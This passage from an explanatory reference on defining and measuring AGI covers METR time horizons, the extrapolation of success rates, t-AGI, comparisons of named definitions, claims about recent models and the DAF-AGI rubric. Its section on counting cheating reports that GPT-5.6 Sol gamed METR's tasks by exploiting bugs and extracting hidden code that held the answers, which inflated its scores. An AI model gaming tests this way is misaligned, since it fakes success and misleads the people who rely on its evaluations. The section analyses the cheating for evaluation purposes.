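where t is the task's length, h50 is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h50 the fraction is 1/2, as it should be.

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. It does not mean that the AI can do every kind of work that takes a person that long, because METR's tasks come mainly from three technical fields and are well specified.

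In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. It could not give a more exact figure because its task set had too few long tasks to measure reliably beyond that point. The 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. Someone who needs the model to succeed four times in five could therefore overestimate the length of task it can handle if they saw only the 50% horizon.

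METR published newer values than these in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

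The horizon estimates are imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The trend over time is steadier, because many errors affect old and new models alike. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

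Success rates on real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do.

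The chart would be wrong as a description of all work, but METR says that its tasks are "cleaner" than real jobs and that its horizons reflect what a new hire or freelancer could do without knowing the project. OpenAI's figures come from different models and partly from estimates, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Naam's criticism still applies to anyone who uses the horizon as evidence that a system meets a definition covering most economically valuable work, because a success rate measured on one set of tasks doesn't carry over to another.

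### From 80% to 99%

For many jobs, an 80% success rate is far too low. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Someone who handles a thousand insurance claims a year at an 80% success rate gets 200 wrong. With two points on the curve, we can calculate what it implies for higher success rates.

The odds of success are p / (1 − p), and the formula for the curve makes them equal to (h50 / t)^β. The natural logarithm of the odds is called the logit, so at the horizon h(p) for success rate p,

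logit p = β · ln(h50 / h(p))

The same equation holds at 80%:

logit 0.8 = β · ln(h50 / h80)

Dividing the first by the second removes β, and rearranging gives

h(p) = h50 × (h80 / h50)^(logit p / logit 0.8)

For Claude Mythos Preview, h50 is 960 minutes and h80 is 186 minutes, so h80 / h50 is 0.194. The odds of success are 4 to 1 at 80% and 99 to 1 at 99%, so the exponent is ln 99 / ln 4 = 3.31. The 99% horizon is then 960 × 0.194^3.31, or about 4 minutes.

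| Success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| 95% | 29 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 16 seconds |

**Everything below the 80% row is an illustration that extrapolates beyond the data, not a METR result.** The 99% value is a maximum on this curve because 16 hours is a minimum for the 50% horizon (h50). If the true 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the 99% horizon would drop to about 50 seconds. The implied 99% horizon drops because a wider gap between the 50% and 80% horizons means that success rises more gradually as tasks get shorter.

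The calculation depends on the curve having the same shape at both ends, and there is evidence against this. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, although some take people ten times as long as others. The 4-minute estimate falls in that range. If Fithian is right, a tiny change in the measured success rate could move the 99% horizon from one end of the range to the other.

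METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would ruin the result. If 2% of the short tasks were impossible because of a bug, even a perfect system could not average 99% on them. A tester would also need 299 independent runs, all successful, to show with 95% confidence that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time. Six successes out of six show only that the rate is probably above 61%.

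METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to those at 50% and 80%. That may be right, but the current level is a separate question. For a definition with r = 0.99, today's systems should be scored as unmeasured, with a likely horizon of minutes rather than hours.

### Tying the definition to a length of time

In the 2023 essay *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed adding a length of time to the definition. A system is a *t-AGI* if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are given time t for each task. A one-minute AGI would have to beat experts at tasks like answering questions about a short text, a one-hour AGI at tasks like sitting an exam, and a one-month AGI at tasks like writing a large piece of software. We can then ask for the longest t at which a system qualifies, rather than whether it is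 AGI.

This resembles METR's horizon, but the two differ in most of the template's parameters.

| Parameter | t-AGI | METR's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Most cognitive tasks | Mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity |
| Human time | A limit on the expert | How long successful people took |
| Level | Better than most experts in time t | Passes a fixed test |
| Success probability | Blank | 50% |

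A 16-hour METR horizon therefore doesn't make a system a 16-hour AGI. The system could be excellent at coding but poor at negotiating a contract, and passing a test half the time doesn't show that it beats most experts.

Although Ngo's definition doesn't state r, its time limit affects how reliable the system has to be. In the earlier example, the accountant gets 95% of tax returns right with a day for each, and the system gets 80% right in a second. If an accountant with only ten minutes for each return gets 20% right, the system would beat the accountant and pass on this task for t = 10 minutes, but it would fail for t = 1 day. t-AGI therefore partly answers the question about Marcus's wording, because human reliability is easier to specify once we say how long the human has.

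It is only partial because "beats" could refer to one attempt or the average of many. A scorer should also write the required success rate, r, into the definition, for example "beats most experts given one day, on at least 90% of tries".

### How to count cheating

A success rate also depends on what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

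METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. A factor of 24 is about a year and a half of progress at the four-month doubling time Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

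Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model did the work as instructed, which is what a definition about replacing workers needs. It may underestimate what the model can do, since a model that found a shortcut might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had not been there. Discarding the attempts avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which made the interval extremely wide. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model could get a passing grade by any means. That could be useful for studying how models defeat tests, but an employer who asked for working software would not accept a copied answer key.

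For most definitions of AGI, a scorer should therefore count cheating as failure and publish the other results alongside that score. The scorer should also report the cheating rate separately, because an employer can try again after an honest failure but may not notice a faked success until somebody relies on it.

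## Placing definitions on one scale

Several people have tried to order definitions of AGI from undemanding to demanding. This works for some groups of definitions, but not for all of them together, although people often call one definition "weak" and another "strong" as if they all had a place on one scale. If they did, a scorer could replace the separate grades for breadth (G), consistency across abilities (C) and consistency across attempts (R) with a single number.

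### The undemanding end

The least demanding view that people seriously defend is that AGI arrived in 2023 with GPT-4. The argument has three steps:

1. Researchers adopted the term AGI to set their work apart from narrow AI, so it means AI that isn't narrow. People who worry about AI risk tend to use it for a system that would kill everyone unless it was aligned, but they don't get to redefine the researchers' term.
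2. GPT-4 isn't narrow.
3. So GPT-4 is AGI.

Defenders of this view also make the stronger claim that GPT-4 is at human level. They say that on most tasks that can be set, done and graded entirely in text, it does at least as well as a random person who speaks the language. Critics who list its weaknesses are usually comparing it with experts. Like most people, GPT-4 can't write a coherent series of novels or run a large engineering project.

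Step 2 is hard to deny, but step 1 is only partly right. In Scientific American, Bryson recalls that the researchers who used the term were openly pursuing a system that could do everything humans can. They were contrasting narrow AI with a very ambitious goal, and many systems are neither narrow nor close to that goal.

The human-level claim depends on how we weight the tasks. Most text tasks are short, such as rewording an email, so GPT-4 does well if every task counts once. If we weight tasks by the hours people spend on them, long projects count for much more. The argument also includes no minimum success rate, so its definition gets R.0.

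Some people accept the argument but think the resulting definition is useless. They say that humans matter because together they can keep developing new technology without any obvious limit, and that GPT-4 can't do this, so they would rather keep the word AGI for a system that could. Interconnects' *AGI is what you want it to be* instead defines AGI as an AI system that is "generally useful", which is about as mild as "not narrow".

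### Definitions that most people would fail

Another proposal divides AGI into three levels:

- *Baby AGI* can solve unfamiliar problems at a level well within the human range, even if it is below average.
- *Weak AGI* reasons as well as an average person, but may lack long-term memory, perception or the ability to keep learning.
- *Strong AGI* can do everything the average person can do on a computer.

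These three levels fit on one scale because each includes the one before it and adds something. The proposal responds to definitions that require a system to do whatever *any* human can do. Nobody can compose symphonies, prove new theorems and also translate Finnish, so such a definition describes the abilities of the whole species. The proposal's supporters complain that people call this standard "human-level" and then cite current systems' failure to meet it as evidence that human-level AI is far away, although almost every human would fail too.

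This is a fair complaint about anyone who argues that way. But critics reply that a definition most people meet leaves out the reason for caring about AGI, because the discoveries and dangers associated with AGI require abilities most people lack. Supporters of such a definition answer that "superintelligence" is already the word for a system with those abilities. Both concepts are useful, and the dispute is mostly about which one to call AGI.

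As with translating Finnish, the average person is a poor comparison for anything that takes training. Most people don't know the rules of chess, but it would be odd to call a system general if it couldn't learn to play a decent game. One solution is to compare the system with an average person who has trained in the task for a month, which is a standard ordinary people could still meet.

### A list of named definitions

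A 2022 list gives a name to each of 18 definitions of AGI, so that people arguing about it can specify which one they mean. The table shows eight of them, roughly from easiest to hardest to meet.

| Name | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Nano AGI | Beat random guessing on a multiple-choice test it was not trained on |
| OG Turing AGI | Pass as a woman in a ten-minute chat more often than a randomly chosen man does |
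| Gold Turing AGI | Reliably pass as human in a two-hour test |
| Truck AGI | Drive a truck from the East Coast of the US to the West Coast |
| Book AGI | Write a bestseller of at least 200 pages from a prompt of one paragraph or less |
| Lawyer AGI | Beat a human lawyer in a court case whose outcome was not obvious |
| Hyperhuman AGI | Do anything on a computer that any human can do |
| Impossible AGI | Nothing would be enough, because no machine can be truly general |

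The names are useful, but the definitions don't fall in a single order. A system could meet Truck AGI without being able to hold a conversation, or Gold Turing AGI without being able to drive. Truck, Book and Lawyer AGI are hard to meet, but each tests only one kind of work.

They also differ in how reliable the system has to be. OG Turing AGI sets a success rate relative to people (R.3). Truck AGI, read literally, requires only one successful crossing, even if the previous nine attempts failed. Another definition on the list, adapted from a forecasting question by Matthew Barnett, requires, among other things, a score of at least 75% in every subject of a question set and 90% on average. This is a rare example of a minimum set below the average, as in grade C.3.

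Another definition requires AI to be able to replace more than half of all jobs. Some people object that no human could do half of all jobs, so this describes something superhuman. Others think a capable person could learn more than half of them with about three weeks of training, because so many are like working as a cashier or on an assembly line. They could both be right, because "half of all jobs" could mean the jobs of half of all workers or half of all occupations.

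### Whether the goalposts moved

People who think AGI has already arrived often accuse everyone else of making the definition stricter over time. They say a system that could play chess and talk about the game would have counted as AGI in 2010, and that systems could do this by about 2021. Now people often use "AGI" to mean a system that could replace an AI company's own programmers, which used to be called "seed AI".

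But written definitions from before 2010 required more than playing chess and holding a conversation. In their 2007 book, Goertzel and Pennachin admitted that general intelligence was not fully defined, but loosely described AGI as a system that has some understanding of itself and control over itself, and can learn to solve problems it didn't know about when it was built. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson wrote that human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the tasks people are paid to do. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) still lists this "employment test" among proposed tests, and no system met it in 2021.

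The evidence that AI has passed other old tests is also weaker than it looks. GPT-4.5 persuaded judges that it was the human in 73% of five-minute conversations, but Gold Turing AGI requires a two-hour test. AI models now score above 100, the human average, on some IQ tests, but so did a student's program in 2003. That program had about 960 lines of code, recognised a few common types of question and could do nothing else.

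The field as a whole probably didn't raise its standard for AGI, because it never agreed on one. Individual people may have raised theirs, and comparing what the same person wrote before and after a system met their definition would show whether they did.

### Todd's answer

Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, argues that AGI hasn't arrived by any of four prominent definitions: Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues), the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues, OpenAI's Charter, and one by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who requires a system to be at least as good as humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Todd wrote before GPT-6 Astra came out. He listed several things that AI still did worse than almost any human:

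- managing a project that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom
- navigating visually, for example to pilot a drone
- dealing with people who are trying to scam it
- learning from more than about a week of experience

Some of these gaps may have narrowed since then. Some people say that current models are intelligent enough and only need the right software around them. Todd replies that some of the gaps are in the models' own skills, and that if nobody has built the software yet, we don't have AGI.

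Todd and the people who call GPT-4 AGI could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because he compares AI with skilled workers rather than random people. He chooses skilled workers because employers hire specialists. He also reads some definitions strictly. For example, he takes the Charter to mean that we would prefer to hire an AI for almost any job, although it says only "most" valuable work.

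Both sides also think their definition is better for warning people. Todd worries that if we call today's systems AGI, people will conclude that AGI is no big deal. Supporters of the terms "baby", "weak" and "strong" AGI worry that a demanding definition makes AGI seem far off and hides how fast AI is improving. Both effects are plausible, but we can't use them to decide what the word means.

Todd would prefer to replace AGI with more precise milestones, and describes five used by the forecasting group AI Futures, which form two sequences. The first measures skill at AI research, from a system that can do all of a project's coding to one far better than the best human researcher. The second covers virtually all cognitive tasks, from matching top experts to far exceeding them. A system could complete the first sequence without reaching any milestone in the second if it was brilliant at AI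 research but couldn't practise law.

### Eight definitions side by side

The next table grades eight definitions on breadth and both kinds of consistency. **The grades are judgments made for this reference**, and another scorer might change some of them. Each interval runs from the mildest defensible reading of a definition to the strictest. The comparison group is in brackets.

| Definition | Breadth | Consistency across abilities | Consistency across attempts |
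|---|---|---|---|
| Truck AGI (truck drivers) | G.1–G.2: one job with several related tasks | C.0: only driving counts | R.1–R.3: one crossing, or as dependable as a driver |
| "Not narrow" (none) | G.3: needs several domains | C.0: allows any gap | R.0: no rate |
| OpenAI's Charter (people doing the work) | G.3–G.4: most value could lie in a few domains | C.1: "most" allows gaps anywhere | R.0–R.3: "outperform" may or may not cover errors |
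| Competent AGI (median skilled adult) | G.4: a wide range of non-physical tasks | C.1–C.2: learning new skills may be compulsory | R.0–R.3: a percentile may or may not cover errors |
| Strong AGI (average person) | G.4–G.5: everything such a person does on a computer | C.4: "everything" allows no gaps | R.0–R.3: "can do" gives no rate, but people's own rate may be implied |
| Ten abilities (well-educated adult) | G.4: leaves out physical abilities and some senses | C.4: needs full marks on all ten | R.2–R.3: pass marks are often around 80% of questions |
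| Marcus's definition (humans) | G.4–G.5: "general", like human intelligence | C.1–C.4: does not mention gaps | R.3–R.4: reliability "comparable to (or beyond)" human |
| All human cognitive capabilities (humans) | G.5: "all" | C.4: "all" allows no gaps | R.0–R.3: no rate, but people's own rate may be implied |

One definition certainly ranks above or ties with another if its mildest reading is at least as strict as the other's strictest reading in all three columns. This is true of only 8 of the 28 pairs. Six of these pairs place "Not narrow" below every other definition except Truck AGI. In the other two, Marcus's definition ranks above Truck AGI and either above or equal to the Charter.

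More pairs can be ranked if we fill the same blank in the same way. The Charter, Competent AGI, strong AGI and "all human cognitive capabilities" all leave the success rate open. If we give all four the same rate, we can rank six more pairs, and five definitions form a line:

"not narrow" → Charter → Competent AGI → strong AGI → all human cognitive capabilities

Some neighbours on this line could tie, such as the last two.

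However, this line ignores the comparison group. Strong AGI only has to match the average person, while Competent AGI has to match the median skilled adult. A system that did everything on a computer exactly as well as the average person would be strong AGI but not Competent AGI, because its legal advice and most of its other professional work would be terrible. A system that matched professionals at most tasks but couldn't learn from yesterday's mistakes might be Competent AGI but not strong AGI. Once we include performance level, we can't rank either definition above the other.

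On every reading, "not narrow" requires more breadth than Truck AGI but less reliability. A scorer can rank two definitions that differ this way only by deciding how much breadth matters relative to reliability.

### How weights change the order

Suppose definition X scores 0.9 for breadth and 0.3 for consistency, and definition Y scores 0.4 and 0.9. If breadth has weight w and consistency has weight 1 − w, their totals are

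X = 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.6w

Y = 0.4w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.5w

The totals are equal when 1.1w = 0.6, so w is about 0.55.

| Weight on breadth | X | Y | More demanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.70 | Y |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Y |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.60 | X |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.55 | X |

With equal weights, Y is more demanding. A scorer who thinks breadth matters slightly more could give it a weight of 0.6 and get the opposite result, and we would struggle to show that either scorer was wrong. If one definition scores higher on both demands, it ranks higher whatever the weights, so the weights matter only for pairs in which each definition scores higher on one demand.

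Scoring real definitions raises another problem. Grades show order but not distance, so the step from G.3 to G.4 might be much bigger than the step from G.1 to G.2. If we ignore this and divide each grade by the highest one available, "not narrow" scores 0.6 for breadth and 0 for consistency across attempts. Truck AGI scores 0.2 for breadth and 0.25 for consistency on its mildest reading, and 0.4 and 0.75 on its strictest. "Not narrow" is then the more demanding definition when the weight on breadth is above 0.38 on the mild reading, or 0.79 on the strict one.

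People have still asked for a single number. One suggestion was a scale on which Gato, a 2022 DeepMind system that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm, might score 3.5 and the average human 8.7. The worry is that developers would aim to raise the number. If breadth had a weight of 0.7 and reliability 0.3, adding 0.1 to a system's breadth would raise its total by 0.07, while the same gain in reliability would add only 0.03. Developers would then have a reason to add new features before fixing the old ones. Publishing separate scores for breadth and reliability doesn't prevent this, but it shows which one has been neglected.

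### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might later decide AGI was created around that time, perhaps with that model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Three days later, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Fortune (2026) reported that Gary Marcus asked whether Huang, whose post credited Nvidia's chips, had a financial incentive to say so. Such an incentive is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't make the claim false.

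Marcus's other objection, that Huang had given no evidence and no definitions, matters more. AGI Society also found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition or a test. Huang and Brockman may not have had one particular model in mind, either. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, reported that Huang had already made the claim in March, months before Astra came out. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes Brockman as saying that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one".

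Astra clearly meets only one of the eight definitions in the table, "not narrow". GPT-4 met that definition in 2023, so meeting it doesn't show that AGI arrived in September 2026. Astra very probably fails "all human cognitive capabilities", because lacking even one capability is enough to fail, and nobody has shown Astra driving a truck.

Astra probably fails Marcus's definition too. Live Science gives its rate of made-up answers as 4.2% on OpenAI's internal tests, but 51% on tests by the independent firm Artificial Analysis. The figures come from different tests and don't conflict, but the 51% rate is far from the reliability of a careful person. Astra also did worse than its predecessor on some independent tests, including tests of customer service and reasoning about long documents.

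OpenAI's Charter is the obvious standard for a claim by OpenAI's president. Business Standard divides the Charter's definition into breadth and autonomy, and says that Astra goes further on autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model. Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests whether a model can automate a workflow with several steps. These scores don't establish that Astra meets the definition, even if 59.3% counts as "most", because benchmark tasks are not a representative sample of economically valuable work and neither score shows that Astra outperforms the people who do that work. OpenAI didn't formally claim in its launch materials that Astra is AGI.

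The published results are not enough to tell whether a system meets the definitions of Competent AGI, strong AGI or the ten abilities. For example, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, but to apply the definition of strong AGI, we would also need to know how an average person does on the same tasks.

AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of several systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalize and verify it. If a definition requires one system to have a wide range of abilities, a company doesn't meet it by spreading those abilities across several systems.

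Marcus judged Astra by ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed for a bet. They treat success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality, and Marcus said that Astra managed one or two. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses him of raising the standard, because he had helped write the ten-ability definition and then switched to a list that includes tasks closer to superintelligence.

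Forrester is right that the two standards differ, since the bet includes Nobel-calibre discoveries, which almost no human could make. But Marcus and Brundage published the ten tasks at the end of 2024, and the ten-ability definition came out in October 2025. Marcus therefore chose the harder of two tests he had already endorsed, rather than inventing a harder one after seeing Astra. Scoring Astra on the ten abilities would show whether that choice made a difference.

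### Claims made in November 2026

Mollick did define AGI when he assessed a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He required an AI to be "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people do on a computer. He concluded that Fable was "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still fell well behind people in important areas of many tasks.

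Mollick's definition would probably get G.4, C.1 and R.0–R.3, like the mildest reading of Competent AGI but with experts as the comparison. Since the definition covers only "most" tasks, weakness in a minority of them shouldn't disqualify a system. Fable's gaps would disqualify it only if they put it below expert level on about half of the tasks or more, and Mollick doesn't estimate that share. He may want a higher grade for consistency across abilities than his wording requires.

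His demonstrations show that Fable can do impressive things, but with only one success at each task, they show little about how reliably it would do them. From a single prompt, Fable worked out how to control a small keyboard with light-up keys and wrote six games for it. When asked to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues of a newsletter for sales reps.

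The dispute then moved to superintelligence. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Two days later, Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. His post didn't identify a model or present specific evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot could match an eight-year-old.

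NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes a user who answered that the 17-year-old had also had 17 years of training. That is a good reply to the comparison of learning speeds, but AI still lacks the skills in question. Musk was judging AI by its best result, and LeCun by ordinary physical tasks that it still does badly. If one extraordinary proof is enough, a system could be superintelligent without even meeting "not narrow", although we would expect superintelligence to require more than any definition of AGI.

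## Scoring with a rubric, and whether scorers agree

The grades above for eight definitions are one scorer's judgments. To check whether someone else would give the same grades, we need a second person to apply a *rubric*, a fixed list of criteria with rules for assigning a level on each. In June 2026, J. E. Aguilera Briones, a postdoctoral researcher in Mexico, published a rubric for definitions of AGI, called the Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI), in the preprint *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*.

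DAF-AGI scores definitions of AGI on how well each would work as a public rule for deciding whether a system is AGI. It doesn't score AI systems or measure how demanding a definition is. A definition could describe intelligence well and still score low if two competent judges couldn't use it to reach the same verdict.

### Five criteria and an audit

A scorer marks the definition high, partial or low on five criteria and writes down a reason for each mark.

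| Criterion | High | Partial | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, operationalizability | Gives a test or threshold whose result other people could reproduce | Gives a procedure, but leaves open something that could change the verdict | Gives no way for a system to fail |
| C2, generality | Requires breadth, through domains that nobody can quietly change after seeing the results or through tasks the system was not prepared for | Requires breadth, but whoever applies the definition selects or adjusts the tasks | Accepts success on tasks the claimant picks |
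| C3, explicitness on autonomy | States whether AGI must be autonomous, with conditions a judge could check | Suggests a position without stating it | Does not address autonomy |
| C4, reference standard | Specifies the comparison group, or another standard, precisely enough to test | Names a standard but leaves its boundaries open | Leaves the standard unstated, or lets a claimant choose it after seeing the results |
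| C5, procedural stability | Sets the threshold in advance, records revisions and keeps old results interpretable | Keeps broadly the same meaning, but something important can change without a record | Allows changes after the results are known, or without any record |

On C3, a definition that explicitly accepts prompted answers scores as high as one that explicitly requires a system to set its own goals.

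A separate audit, C6, produces no mark. In it, the scorer records who wrote the definition, who stands to gain from a verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether anyone outside can check or appeal, and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones keeps these facts out of the marks because a definition can be clear or vague whether or not its author has a financial interest. Having an interest doesn't make a definition wrong, and the scorer is told not to infer bad motives from it.

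DAF-AGI also has no total score. Adding up the marks would hide the differences the rubric is meant to expose, and the ranking of definitions could depend on how the criteria are weighted. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that even the choice of criteria depends on the purpose. For example, someone who wants a definition to trigger safety precautions early would accept false alarms that a public ruling should avoid.

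### Scores for five kinds of definition

Aguilera Briones sorts definitions into five families by what they count as an achievement and scores one example from each.

| Family | Example scored | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | "Matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive tasks" | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic | OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
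| Levels of capability | *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Mental abilities | The ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning efficiency | Chollet's definition and ARC-AGI-2 | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

No definition gets a high mark for stability (C5). ARC-AGI falls short because its designers made the second version much harder than the first, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable. They announced the change and explained it, but that counts toward the audit rather than C5.

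The reasons for the marks matter more than the marks themselves. The next table gives them for two of the definitions.

| Criterion | OpenAI's Charter | Ten abilities |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Partial: does not settle which occupations count, or whether a system must be in use | High: adapts standard human tests that other people can repeat |
| C2 | Partial: covers many kinds of work, but somebody has to choose the occupations when applying it | High: an earlier theory fixes the domains |
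| C3 | Partial: names autonomy but gives no condition to check | Partial: leaves out independent action without stating whether prompted answers are enough |
| C4 | Partial: implies a comparison with workers, but not how good or how expensive they are | High: specifies a well-educated adult |
| C5 | Partial: keeps no record of how the list of occupations might change | Partial: the domains are stable, but the tests, weights and memory conditions can change |

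A careful second scorer could change at least three of these ten marks. For example, the Charter explicitly requires autonomy but gives no way to check it, so it meets only half the rule for "high" on C3. The Charter doesn't fit "partial" either, because that rule covers definitions that don't state a position.

The other two doubtful marks belong to the ten abilities. Because Hendrycks and colleagues don't set a fixed exam, two graders could choose different tests and get different results, which sounds more like "partial" on C1. On C4, the stated comparison is a well-educated adult, but full marks for induction require a result in the top 10% of people. (The high mark on C1 means only that people can repeat the procedure. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether human tests measure the same abilities in machines.)

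### Weaknesses in the evidence

All four low marks went to the performance definition, which nobody had proposed. Aguilera Briones acknowledges writing it by combining common phrases from the literature. A real definition from the same family would probably score higher. Shane Legg's definition, which Marcus criticised, should get at least "partial" on C4, because "typical human" names a comparison group, and on C2, because "virtually all" cognitive tasks requires breadth. Without the invented definition, the remaining 20 marks are 8 high and 12 partial. No definition that somebody holds has yet been shown to receive the rubric's lowest mark, apart from one position that rejects definitions altogether.

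The preprint also uses the definitions to judge a claim that AGI has arrived because AI outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The performance definition could support the claim, the result under the Charter was unclear without evidence about jobs, and the other three definitions didn't support it. These verdicts rest on sources from 2024 and 2025, when the best entry in the ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 24% on the private puzzles. Systems have improved a lot since then, so the verdicts need redoing. The marks in the table are less likely to be out of date, because they depend mainly on the wording of the definitions.

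None of the criteria scores how often a definition requires a system to succeed, so a definition that requires success in 51% of attempts could get the same marks as one that requires 99%. That is reasonable for a rubric that measures clarity, but it should at least check whether a definition states a rate. C1 could cover this, since a missing rate can change the verdict, but its rule doesn't mention success rates.

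Adding reliability as a sixth scored criterion would fix the problem. A definition could score "high" if it states a success rate and how to measure it, "partial" if it describes reliability only in words, as Marcus's does, and "low" if it doesn't address reliability, which would give the Charter its first low mark.

Aguilera Briones concedes most of the general criticism, describing the preprint's evidence as an argument for plausibility, not a validation, because one person chose and scored the cases. Aguilera Briones also acknowledges that nobody has tested whether scorers agree, nobody else has supplied definitions, and no institution has adopted the rubric. The preprint's defense of using only three levels is that more would suggest a precision the evidence doesn't have. This is persuasive for now because the boundaries between the existing levels are already unclear.

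Aguilera Briones also tried grouping the definitions by whether they are based on output or the capacity behind it. The verdicts on the arrival claim still diverged. But Aguilera Briones designed both groupings and acknowledges in the preprint that this is not an independent test.

### Whether the rubric fails its own audit

The audit covers who wrote a definition and who benefits from it. A critic could ask the same about DAF-AGI, whose author wrote the criteria, applied them and would benefit professionally if governments adopted them. Aguilera Briones makes three main replies to this criticism.

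DAF-AGI does not give a verdict on whether a system is AGI. A company may gain or lose billions from such a verdict, while Aguilera Briones gains only if people use the rubric, however any particular system scores. This contrast is fair up to a point, but the preprint's political conclusion, that governments need the ability to challenge imported definitions, supports Aguilera Briones's wider research programme. The preprint discloses this and asks readers to take it into account.

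Another reply is that the audit requires accountability rather than authors without interests, who may not exist. DAF-AGI's author and rules are public, so anyone can apply the rules and publish different marks. Until somebody does, though, the author is the only person who has certified the results.

The last reply, which is right, is that if a rubric were disqualified because its author has values, every standard would fail, including the critic's own. But Aguilera Briones admits that the choice of criteria reflects a personal view of what a definition is for, and that disclosing this view doesn't remove it. None of the replies shows whether the marks are repeatable, because an author can be entirely open about an interest and still be the only person who would give those marks.

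### Measuring agreement

*Inter-rater agreement* is how closely independent scorers' marks match. The simplest measure, raw agreement, is the share of marks that are the same. Suppose a second scorer marks the same five definitions and, like Aguilera Briones, gives 8 high, 13 partial and 4 low. If 18 of the 25 marks match, raw agreement is 72%.

But some marks would match even if both scorers had dealt them out at random. The chance that both give "high" to the same cell is (8/25)², or 10.2%. It is (13/25)², or 27.0%, for "partial" and (4/25)², or 2.6%, for "low". Together these come to about 40%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

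κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here κ = (0.72 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.53. The scorers are about halfway from chance agreement (κ = 0) to perfect agreement (κ = 1). A common rule of thumb calls this moderate.

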